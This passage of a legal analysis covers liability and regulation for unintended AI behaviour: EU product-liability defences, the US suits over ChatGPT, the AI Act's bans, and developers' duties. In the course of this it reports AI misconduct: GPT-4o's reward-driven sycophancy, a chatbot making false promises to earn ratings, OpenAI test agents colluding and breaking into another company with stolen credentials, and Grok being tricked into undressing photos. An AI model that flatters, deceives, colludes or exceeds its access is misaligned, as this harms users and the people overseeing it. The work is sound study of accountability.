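The manufacturer of a system that keeps learning might argue that the defect appeared only after the system went on the market. That is normally a defence under Article 11, but not if the defect is due to software within the manufacturer's control or to a failure to supply the updates needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can send updates, which a company running its model in the cloud can always do.

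Learning can change a system so much that the law treats it as a new product. Where safety legislation sets no other threshold, one of the conditions is that the manufacturer did not foresee the change in its original risk assessment. Failing to foresee the change therefore counts against the manufacturer, because a new product starts a new ten-year period in which people can sue.

### How the family could prove its case

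The family must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, though they cannot see why the assistant acted as it did. Once they have shown enough evidence to make their claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets and prevent excessive searches. The company may have to compile new documents, and the court can require it to present the evidence in a form that outsiders can understand. A clear presentation would help anyone trying to follow a record as long as the OpenAI agents' message board.

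The directive also tells courts to presume some facts unless the defendant disproves them:

| What has happened or what the claimant has shown | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The defect |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use | The defect |
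| The product is defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage | The causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The family could probably rely on the third row, because a cooker that turns on by itself is about as obvious a malfunction as the directive's example of an exploding glass bottle. The first row resembles Yao's proposal to hold missing logs against whoever controlled them.

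The last row matters most for less visible harms, such as the imagined balance disorder that developed over months of conversation with a model. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of technology that can make proof too difficult, and claimants don't have to explain how the system works inside. They must still show that a defect or causal link is "likely", which the directive doesn't define. National laws may also differ on how difficult proof has to be. Reed Smith found less demanding wording in the Finnish and Swedish proposals, which may conflict with the directive's ban on stricter national rules.

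### The development-risk defence

A manufacturer that has lost on all these points can still use the *development-risk defence* if it can prove that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. The 1985 directive already included this defence, and the European Court of Justice gave the main interpretation of it in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997).

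Britain's version of the defence depended on what "a producer of products of the same description" might be expected to discover. The European Commission complained that this turned strict liability into negligence, because a manufacturer could win by showing that it had followed the usual practice of its industry. The Court dismissed the complaint, partly because the Commission couldn't point to any British court that had read the law that way. But it also held that the relevant knowledge is the most advanced in any field, whatever the manufacturer itself knew, provided that the knowledge was accessible at the time.

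The Court's adviser, Advocate General Tesauro, had illustrated accessibility with two studies. Mondaq's *Hepatitis C Judgment* describes the first, which an American university researcher published in an international English-language journal. A manufacturer ought to know about that study. An academic in Manchuria published the second in Chinese in a local journal, and a European manufacturer could be excused for missing it. A competitor's secret test results would presumably be inaccessible too.

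A developer can't rely on the defence that a defect could not have been discovered just by showing that it never tested its model. If researchers had published a method that would have revealed the problem, it doesn't matter that the developer didn't use it. The English Court of Appeal took a similar approach in *Abouzaid v Mothercare* (2000), after an elastic strap on a pushchair accessory sprang back and its buckle injured a boy's eye. Nobody had reported such an accident before, but the defence failed because a simple practical test would have revealed the danger.

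Article 11 still allows software developers to use the development-risk defence, which is that nobody could have discovered the defect. The exception for software under the manufacturer's control removes only the defence that the defect arose after the product's release, though continuing control may make the development-risk defence harder to prove. Under the 1985 directive, the test was what was known when the product entered circulation. The new directive refers to that date "or" the period in which the manufacturer controlled the product, and recital 52 mentions only the period of control.

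A developer will argue that it need only show that the defect was undiscoverable at launch. A claimant will answer that the developer must prove the defect stayed undiscoverable for as long as the developer controlled the model. The claimant's reading fits the recital and makes more sense for a service that the developer can change every day. Under that reading, the first victims of the balance disorder would probably lose, but the developer could not use the defence against people who fell ill after researchers had described the disorder.

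Member states can also remove the defence. They may keep existing laws that do so if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also introduce new ones for specific categories of product if the measures are proportionate and serve a public interest, but they must first wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether, and Germany will keep it except for genetically engineered products. A state could therefore probably make developers liable for undiscoverable defects in AI agents, though it would have to justify singling out these products.

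Producers may rarely use the defence. Fondazione Rosselli, an Italian research institute that studied it for the Commission in the early 2000s, found that its use in Europe was "still rather limited". AI could make it more common, since developers can sincerely say they don't understand how their products work.

### Infected blood and an undetectable defect

A producer can know that a product is dangerous without understanding it. Mr Justice Burton had to separate these two kinds of knowledge in the English High Court case *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001). The 114 claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions given from March 1988 onwards, according to legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II*. Doctors had known since the 1970s that transfusions sometimes passed on a form of hepatitis that they couldn't yet identify. At first no test could show which bags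 of blood carried the virus, and hospitals couldn't stop giving transfusions.

The blood authorities argued that the public could not expect the impossible. But Burton held that people were entitled to expect clean blood, and that an infected bag was defective even if no precaution could have prevented the infection. CMS's *The Hepatitis C case* treats the ruling as the first major British decision on strict product liability.

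The authorities then relied on the development-risk defence, because nobody could have discovered the defect in any particular bag. Burton rejected this too, because everyone in the field knew that some bags were infected. He held that a producer that knows of a risk and continues to supply the product is responsible for the injuries. He thought this applied even to a producer with a duty to supply, which could insure against the cost.

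### A fault in one command out of ten million

Suppose the home assistant's developer had seen the cooker problem in testing. It happened about once in ten million commands, and the engineers never found out what caused it. If two million households each give the assistant 20 commands a day, it will turn on a cooker in about four homes a day. The developer can predict that number quite well, but can't predict which homes will be affected.

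The development-risk defence fails on Burton's reasoning because the developer knew of the risk. Its excuse that it could not say which command would go wrong is the same one the blood authorities offered. The developer's position is weaker than theirs in one respect, because no hospital depended on its product.

The developer would do better to argue that the assistant isn't defective. Burton accepted that the public can't complain about obvious dangers, such as those of knives and alcohol, and it mattered in the blood case that doctors knew of the risk while the public did not. Most people now know that AI systems make mistakes, but knowing that a chatbot may get a date wrong is not the same as accepting that a device may start a fire. A long list of warnings wouldn't solve the developer's problem either, because recital 31 rules out avoiding liability "simply by listing all conceivable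 side effects of a product".

The developer could also point out that an infected bag differed from a normal one, whereas every copy of its model is the same. The fault is then part of the design, and courts may be more willing to weigh a design's risks against its benefits. For example, the assistant might turn off forgotten cookers far more often than it turns cookers on by mistake. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about a broken hip implant, another English judge disagreed with Burton and held that courts could consider whether a risk was avoidable and what benefits came with it. European courts also don't have to follow Burton, because his decision concerned the old directive and Britain has since left the Union.

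His reasoning is harder to apply if the developer had never seen the cooker problem and knew only that its model occasionally took actions nobody requested. Whether the risk was "known" then depends on how the court describes it, as in the cases of the paraffin lamp and the asbestos cover. The doctors' knowledge in the blood case was also fairly general, since they knew transfusions could cause hepatitis before anyone had identified the virus. By analogy, a developer that knows its assistant sometimes acts without instructions and can operate a cooker should count as knowing the risk. If courts accept that, the defence will rarely protect the developers of AI agents, because unrequested actions are now a well-known risk. It would still protect the developer whose model caused the first cases of the balance disorder.

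This approach gives developers little reason to avoid ordinary testing, since they would lose the defence whether or not they had run the tests. But it can give them a reason to avoid developing new kinds of test. A company that invents a test and finds a defect no one else could have found loses the defence, and the injured person can ask the court to order disclosure of the results.

### Compensation without a prohibition

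The directive does not forbid anything. If the company finds it cheaper to pay for four fires a day than to withdraw the assistant, no authority can use the directive to fine it or stop sales. Regulators would need other laws for that, such as product-safety rules or the bans in the EU AI Act.

The directive also doesn't deal well with accidents during testing. A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service (used it commercially in the Union for the first time). OpenAI could make this argument about the unreleased model that carried out most of the July break-in, even if the agents had wiped a European customer's family photographs.

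Another proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue under national fault-based laws, which cover more kinds of harm. The Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in a debate on 22 October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants them to cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

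Jahangir (2026) writes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that incidents during testing have strengthened the demand for legislation. Reviving the 2022 proposal would only partly meet that demand. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence and connect a developer's carelessness to the harm, but they would still have had to show that the developer was at fault.

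## The ChatGPT injury suits: American product-defect law and a flattering model

The EU directive has a single test for defects, but American courts recognise three kinds, and the kind often determines whether the maker is liable only for dangers it could have foreseen. Families and state governments are now asking those courts to find ChatGPT defective. Many of them blame its tendency to agree with users, including some who were suicidal or deluded. OpenAI has published a fairly candid account of how one version of its model came to agree with users far too much.

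### How GPT-4o became a flatterer

AI developers call excessive agreement *sycophancy*. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that was noticeably more sycophantic than the previous version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, none of which the company had intended.

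OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as scores for correctness, helpfulness and safety, and gives each signal a weight. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

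A small change in weights can be enough to do this. Suppose a user plans to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant, and the model can give an honest reply or a flattering one. In this invented example, the total reward is a weighted average of two scores:

| Reply | Main score | User-feedback score | Total if feedback counts for 10% | Total if feedback counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
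| Honest | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Once feedback counts for more than about 29%, training favours the flattering reply, although nobody has asked for flattery.

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results mostly looked good. Safety tests focused on malicious users and included some questions about suicide and health. A small number of ordinary users tried the new model and seemed to like it. No test specifically tracked sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

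The trial with users was poorly suited to finding the problem. A user whom the model has flattered into a bad decision may well press thumbs-up, like the refund chatbot's satisfied customers. Serious harm may also be too rare to show up. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so a fault that badly affected one user in a million would reach 500 people. A trial with 10,000 users would have only about a 1% chance of including any of them.

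The only warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model before its release. Some said that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on its good test results over these impressions and released the update, a decision it later described as the wrong call. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night staff changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

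### Three kinds of defect and two tests of design

A product has a *manufacturing defect* when it departs from its maker's blueprint, and the maker is liable however careful it was. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) explains that a *design defect* is a danger in the blueprint itself. A *failure to warn* leaves users unaware of a danger that isn't obvious.

Courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Sharkey reports that most courts now use some form of the risk-utility test.

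The version in the American Law Institute's Third Restatement on product liability (1998) considers only foreseeable risks and reasonable alternative designs, which makes it harder on claimants. Sharkey notes that courts have not widely adopted it.

California and Florida, where much of the chatbot litigation is, have been more generous to claimants. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California's Supreme Court allowed claimants to use either test. Once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, and the jury can use hindsight. The same court later limited the consumer-expectations test to products whose safety ordinary people can judge from everyday experience. Florida's Supreme Court rejected the Restatement's approach in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), partly because it thought that approach made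 strict liability too much like negligence.

A developer's claim that it couldn't have foreseen what its model did may therefore succeed in one state and be largely irrelevant in another. If the home assistant that turned on a cooker had burned down a kitchen in Florida, the family could simply argue that nobody expects such a device to start fires.

### Asbestos, antibiotics and unknowable dangers

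New Jersey's Supreme Court once held manufacturers liable for failing to warn of dangers that nobody could have known about. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), workers with asbestos diseases sued the companies that had made the material. The companies argued that nobody could have discovered the danger when they sold the asbestos. The court refused to allow this defence and treated them as if they had known.

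The court reasoned that companies could spread the cost of injuries through their prices, and that juries would struggle to decide what scientists could have discovered decades earlier. It also said that an industry's knowledge depends partly on how much it spends on safety research, so the defence would favour industries that spent little. This is a good argument, but the result was odd, because the court blamed the companies for omitting a warning that, on their account, nobody could have written.

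The same court retreated two years later in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). Carol Ann Feldman had taken an antibiotic as a small child, and it had turned her teeth grey. The court held that a drug company need only warn of dangers that it knew about or could have discovered from information "reasonably available or obtainable", but that the company has to prove the information was out of reach. Feldman could still win for her later doses, because the company had learned of the staining while she was taking the drug. The court confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances, and in most states a maker now has to warn only of dangers that were at least knowable.

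The first people to develop the hypothetical balance disorder from talking to a chatbot would therefore win a warning claim under *Beshada* but probably lose it under *Feldman*. The European development-risk defence leads to much the same result as *Feldman*.

Sycophancy is a much easier case. OpenAI's staff had discussed it, and Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had reported in 2023 that people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one. Even if OpenAI had known nothing, it could have learned of the problem by testing for it, so *Feldman* would not excuse the company.

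### What the families and the states allege

Megan Garcia brought the first prominent case in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. She sued Character Technologies, whose app, Character.AI, lets people talk to invented characters. She also sued the company's founders and Google. She alleged that the app's human-like characters and weak protection for children made it defective. Her claims included strict product liability, failure to warn and negligence. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to continue.

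The parties in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* agreed to settle in January 2026, before the case reached a jury. The court dismissed the suit and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). ABC 17 News reported that the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available.

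Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT isolated him from his family and became his "suicide coach", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) put it. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) grouped *Raine v. OpenAI* with eleven other suits and paused them all until a trial judge was assigned. Lawyers for the families who asked for the grouping claim defective design and failure to warn. They blame ChatGPT's memory of intimate details, show of empathy, heightened sycophancy and way of prolonging conversations.

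Four more people sued in October 2026, and their lawyers expect those cases to join the group, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). None of the grouped cases appears to have reached trial.

The April update can't explain all of these deaths, because Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released it. The grouped suits concern GPT-4o in general, as Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* makes clear. The plaintiffs therefore need to show that the model was defective even when it was working as OpenAI wanted.

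In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. In his *Complaint* (2026), Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier argues that ChatGPT fails both tests of design and that OpenAI gave no adequate warning. Ordinary users, he writes, would not expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence. He also alleges negligence, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices. Penalties for deceptive practices can reach $10,000 for each "willful" violation. This standard is close to negligence, because under Florida law a company acts wilfully if it merely should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

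A federal judge sent the case back to Florida's courts in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction to keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The court does not appear to have ruled on the request.

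Eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. They mainly argue that OpenAI broke consumer-protection laws by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety. They want penalties, damages and changes to the chatbot, and some want to restrict self-improving models until OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Iowa added a claim about the testing of autonomous agents. These suits also appear to be at an early stage.

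Bernard and Hendrix report that the states treat sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and keep them talking. If the states are right, OpenAI intended the flattery. OpenAI's review of the April update supports a middle position, that the company deliberately rewarded what users liked but did not want the flattery that followed.

### Which kind of defect is a trained tendency?

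A claimant would gain most by calling the April flattery a manufacturing defect, because then it wouldn't matter how careful OpenAI had been or what it could have foreseen. The argument is stronger than it may seem, because OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. The update therefore departed from the company's own specification. It matters little that every user got the same model, since a bad batch of steel can cause a manufacturing defect in every car that a factory builds that month.

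But the Model Spec describes what OpenAI wants from a model, while a blueprint describes how to build one. No carmaker wants its cars to roll over on bends, yet courts treat a car that does so as badly designed. If missing the maker's goal were enough to establish a manufacturing defect, nearly every unintended behaviour would qualify. The closest thing to a blueprint for a trained model is its training recipe, meaning the data, the reward signals and how they are weighted. Nothing in OpenAI's review suggests that engineers departed from the recipe for the April update. The recipe produced the flattery, so this is a design defect. If a bug had swapped the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, the result would be better described as a manufacturing defect.

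Some of a model's tendencies may be impossible to trace to any particular choice in training. American courts can still let a jury infer a defect when a product fails in a way that products without defects ordinarily don't, without deciding which kind of defect it was. This would help the family whose cooker turned itself on, but it would help much less with flattery, which is a matter of degree.

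A claim for failure to warn is possible but would address the problem poorly. OpenAI didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and its release notes gave too little detail about what had changed. But a warning that ChatGPT tends to agree with people would do little for a user whom the model had already convinced of a delusion. The claim is stronger once a developer has discovered the problem, because manufacturers can have a duty to warn about dangers they learn of after a sale, as Sharkey explains. OpenAI recognised the sycophancy within days and withdrew the update, which protected users better than a warning would have.

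### Finding a safer alternative

The obvious safer alternative to the April update is the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had been using the week before, and OpenAI showed that it was practical by restoring it in about a day. In most product cases, claimants have to hire an engineer to argue that a safer design was possible. California also lets juries in strict-liability cases hear that a manufacturer improved its design after an accident, while federal courts generally don't allow this evidence to prove a defect.

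This alternative doesn't help the Raines, because their complaint is about the older GPT-4o. They could instead propose removing a feature, such as the memory that carries personal details between conversations. An expert could describe and test that change fairly easily.

Proposing a less sycophantic model is harder. A claimant could suggest giving users' feedback less weight, but nobody would know how the resulting model behaved until someone trained and tested it. It might flatter users less but give worse medical advice. The developer has the data and computers to run that experiment, which the claimant usually lacks. California's rule in *Barker* helps the claimant here because it makes the developer justify the design it chose.

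Uthmeier's proposals in Florida are less useful. One is to build ChatGPT "without the harm-causing features", which assumes that OpenAI can remove the harm and keep the chatbot. Another is to follow OpenAI's scientists' recommendations on safety testing, which is a way to look for a better design but is not itself a design. He may not need to be more specific under Florida's consumer-expectations test.

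### The defendants' replies

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. It says the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Those facts would matter to a jury, but they don't settle the case, because a chatbot that often gives good advice can still do serious damage with other replies, and a defendant can be liable for worsening an existing danger.

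Experts could test part of the causal claim by replaying a conversation. Suppose they ran it 1,000 times each on the model and a safer version, and got 30 dangerous replies from the model and 10 from the safer version. About two-thirds of the model's dangerous replies would then be due to its worse design. That would support a finding that the design was more likely than not responsible for the reply, though not that the reply caused the death. Months of conversation would be much harder to replay, because each answer affects what the user writes next.

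OpenAI also argued that Raine had misused ChatGPT, partly because its terms require minors to have a parent's permission and prohibit using it for self-harm. But American manufacturers generally have to allow for foreseeable misuse, and it is easy to foresee that teenagers will ignore terms of service. In its review of the April update, OpenAI wrote that people had come to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier. This could help OpenAI argue that it did not foresee such use when the early conversations took place, but it weakens that argument for later ones.

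The misuse argument is stronger in three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI says it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It also says it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). To the extent that ChatGPT simply answered his questions accurately, it did what OpenAI wanted, and the suits have little to do with unintended behaviour.

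In the same litigation, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product. Courts have traditionally applied strict liability to physical goods, not to services or ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeal court held that the information in the book was not a product. Sharkey would abandon the distinction between goods and services in AI cases and let product claims proceed where a technology exposes society to grave and widespread harm.

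OpenAI has also relied on the First Amendment, which protects free speech. A widow suing over the shooting replies that the amendment can't shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The judge in *Garcia* said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She also allowed product claims about the app's design, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The case settled before an appeal court reviewed either point, and other judges don't have to follow her rulings.

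Sycophancy is hard to place on one side of her line, because a chatbot flatters people by expressing ideas. But a claimant could show the tendency without asking a court to judge those ideas. An expert could have one test user defend an opinion and another attack it, repeat this for hundreds of topics, and count how often the model agreed with both. A high count would suggest a design fault, whichever opinions were right. To prove that the fault injured someone, the claimant would still have to rely on what the chatbot told that person.

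## The EU AI Act: bans defined by effect, and an exemption for research

The families suing OpenAI want compensation for harm that has already happened, whereas the European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets public authorities forbid some AI systems and fine the companies behind them. One of its bans covers systems that manipulate people, even if nobody set out to change their behaviour. But the Act regulates what companies put on the market, and it exempts most research and testing before a system is released. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the break-in.

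### Manipulation by objective or by effect

Article 5 lists practices that the Act prohibits, such as social scoring. The ban on manipulation is the most relevant to unintended behaviour. It covers subliminal techniques and any that are "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes wording that applies the ban to techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of significantly distorting people's behaviour. A provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) can therefore break the rule without intending to distort anyone's behaviour.

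The word "purposefully" may limit the ban to manipulative techniques that somebody chose deliberately. "Effect" would then matter only when a company deliberately used such a technique and got a different result from the one it wanted. The ban would not cover a model that learned to manipulate people without anyone intending it.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, rejected that narrow reading in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). Under the guidelines, a technique is purposefully manipulative if it objectively aims to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, even if no human intended it to. The Commission recognises that a system may learn such techniques from its training data, or because manipulating the people who rate its answers earns it better scores. The refund chatbot learned to make false promises in the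 second way, and OpenAI gave a similar explanation for GPT-4o's flattery.

The guidelines also apply the bans to general-purpose systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, providers must not release systems that are "reasonably likely" to behave in a prohibited way. This reintroduces something close to a foreseeability test, since a provider can hardly judge what is likely without predicting it. The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A court could still decide that "purposefully" requires a human purpose.

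### What a regulator would still have to prove

Even on the Commission's reading, the effect on people's behaviour is only part of the case. A regulator would have to show that:

1. a company put the system on the EU market, put it into service or used it
2. the system used a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique
3. the technique had the objective or effect of appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision
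4. people therefore made a decision that they would not otherwise have made
5. the decision caused somebody significant harm, or was reasonably likely to

The refund chatbot probably meets the first four conditions, because customers who would have pursued their money gave up after reading a false promise. It would usually fail the fifth, since losing a €40 refund is annoying but not significant.

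The user who put all their savings into a friend's restaurant may have suffered significant harm, but it is harder to prove that flattery caused the decision. A regulator could test this by asking 1,000 volunteers to consider the same investment, half with a flattering model and half with an honest one. If 150 people in the first group decide to invest and only 100 in the second, the flattery changed about 50 decisions. Nobody could tell which 50, but the regulator wouldn't need to know, because a ban applies to a system and not to one person's loss. The regulator would still have to show that the model impaired people's judgement, because good arguments change decisions too. It could, for example, test whether the flattered volunteers had a worse idea of how often restaurants fail.

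Under Recital 29 of the Act, the provider need not have intended significant harm for the ban to apply. But regulators should not presume an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion comes from outside factors that the provider could not reasonably have foreseen. A provider might use this to blame a user's circumstances, much as OpenAI has pointed to Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts.

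A neighbouring ban may fit cases like his better. It covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a social or economic situation, again with either the objective or the effect of distorting their behaviour. It does not contain the word "purposefully". Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists AI toys that encourage children to take risks among the guidelines' examples. It also lists companion systems designed to be engaging as unlikely to cause significant harm, provided they don't use manipulative or deceptive practices. A chatbot developer would surely cite that example in its defence.

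These bans have applied since February 2025. A year later, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action to enforce them.

### Grok and the ban on sexual deepfakes

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X found that its built-in chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs of women to remove most of their clothes. Many posted the results publicly, and some of the images showed children. X restricted the feature in January. Elon Musk, who controls both X and Grok's developer, said he knew of no naked images of minors. He said Grok was meant to refuse illegal requests, but people might sometimes trick it into doing something unexpected. The Commission opened an investigation in January under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms. Article 5 of the AI Act did not clearly prohibit a chatbot from making such images.

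The Commission was already proposing changes to simplify the AI Act, but they included no ban of this kind. The EU's national governments and the European Parliament each added one during the negotiations, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced.

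The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits systems that generate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexual activity, without their explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule if the system is intended to produce such output. A provider also breaks it if the output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", people can obtain it without significantly modifying the system, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct observed or reported misuse.

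The ban therefore covers a general-purpose system whose maker never wanted such images but failed to prevent them. It would clearly have covered Grok in early January. Thousands of people were getting the same result with ordinary requests, so the result was clearly reproducible and further such images were foreseeable.

But Grok's users did ask for the images, so the behaviour was not fully unintended. Suppose instead that a wedding photographer asks a general image editor to move a guest onto a beach, and the editor also removes her dress, which neither the photographer nor the provider wanted. The table applies the rule to this case and some others, assuming that the person shown has not consented.

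| Case | Provider | Business using the system |
|---|---|---|
| An app made for undressing people in photographs | Breach | Breach, if it uses the app for that |
| A general editor with weak filters that undresses people on request | Breach | Breach, if it makes such a request |
| A general editor with excellent filters that somebody evades | No breach, if the provider corrects the problem | Breach, if it evades the filters to make such images |
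| A published model that somebody retrains to remove its safeguards | Probably no breach | Breach, if it uses the model to make such images |
| The photographer's editor, which undresses a guest unasked | Breach, if the result was foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards were inadequate | No breach |

The photographer does not break the rule, because a business breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, and recital 12 expressly excludes accidents. Private individuals who make these images at home fall outside the AI Act, though they may be committing a crime under national law.

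### A filter that misses one image in 100,000

A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, which makes "reproducible" hard to interpret. If the photographer's editor undressed one guest and never did it again, the provider could fairly call the result a freak. If it happened in 2% of beach pictures, a regulator could run the same request 1,000 times and expect about 20 such images, even though it couldn't predict which ones. That should count as reproducible. A rate of one in ten million might not count, although a popular service could still harm someone every day at that rate.

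It is also unclear how good the safeguards must be. The article requires them to prevent the output "reliably". Recital 12 is more lenient, accepting safeguards that match the state of the art and either prevent the output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. If a service received ten million requests a day for sexual images of real people and its filters missed one in 100,000, it would produce 100 illegal images a day. The provider and the victims could reasonably disagree about whether those filters were adequate, even if they were the best in the industry, because 100 illegal images a day would still get through.

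For providers who never wanted this output, the ban works much like negligence, except that a regulator can act before anyone proves an injury. Unforeseeable output would not break the rule the first time. Once someone reported it, the provider could no longer call it unforeseeable and would have to correct it, as the drug company in *Feldman* became responsible for later doses after learning about the staining.

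The legislators also considered how the ban might affect testing. Recital 12 says companies may still develop a system's ability to generate images, because the ban applies to providers only when they put a system on the market or into service. For child abuse material, recital 13 adds that the exceptions in national law can include red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. Such testing matters because a company can hardly check whether its filters work without trying to get past them.

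Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and will take comments until 8 January 2027. The guidelines may settle some of these questions. National authorities will do most of the enforcement, according to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026). But the Commission's AI Office supervises systems that run on a model made by the same group of companies, and systems embedded in the largest online platforms. Grok appears to fall under the AI Office's supervision on both grounds.

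A large company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small company, the limit is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), so the maker of an undressing app with a turnover of €1 million would pay at most €70,000. That may not deter people who build such apps on purpose, though an authority can also order the apps off the market.

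### What developers of the most capable models must do

The Act's bans on manipulation and sexual deepfakes are narrow, and neither covers an agent that breaks into another company's servers. The Act addresses that danger by placing duties on developers, without forbidding the behaviour.

The duties in Article 55 apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their developers must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* names loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation among the risks developers must address.

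A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it, Meta has not, and X signed only the chapter on safety and security (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

The safety chapter distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do (its *propensities*), and developers have to consider both. A model might be able to hack a server but never try, or might try constantly and fail. The listed propensities include acting against human intentions, colluding with other AI systems, and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in the same position would have. OpenAI's agents showed all of these in July, when they used an internal service as a message board and attacked an outside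 company with stolen credentials.

The code describes loss of control as a risk that humans will no longer be able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Developers meet their duty if they looked for this danger and did enough about it, whether or not anybody wanted or predicted the model's behaviour. Hacking law, by contrast, is hard to apply when there is no human intention.

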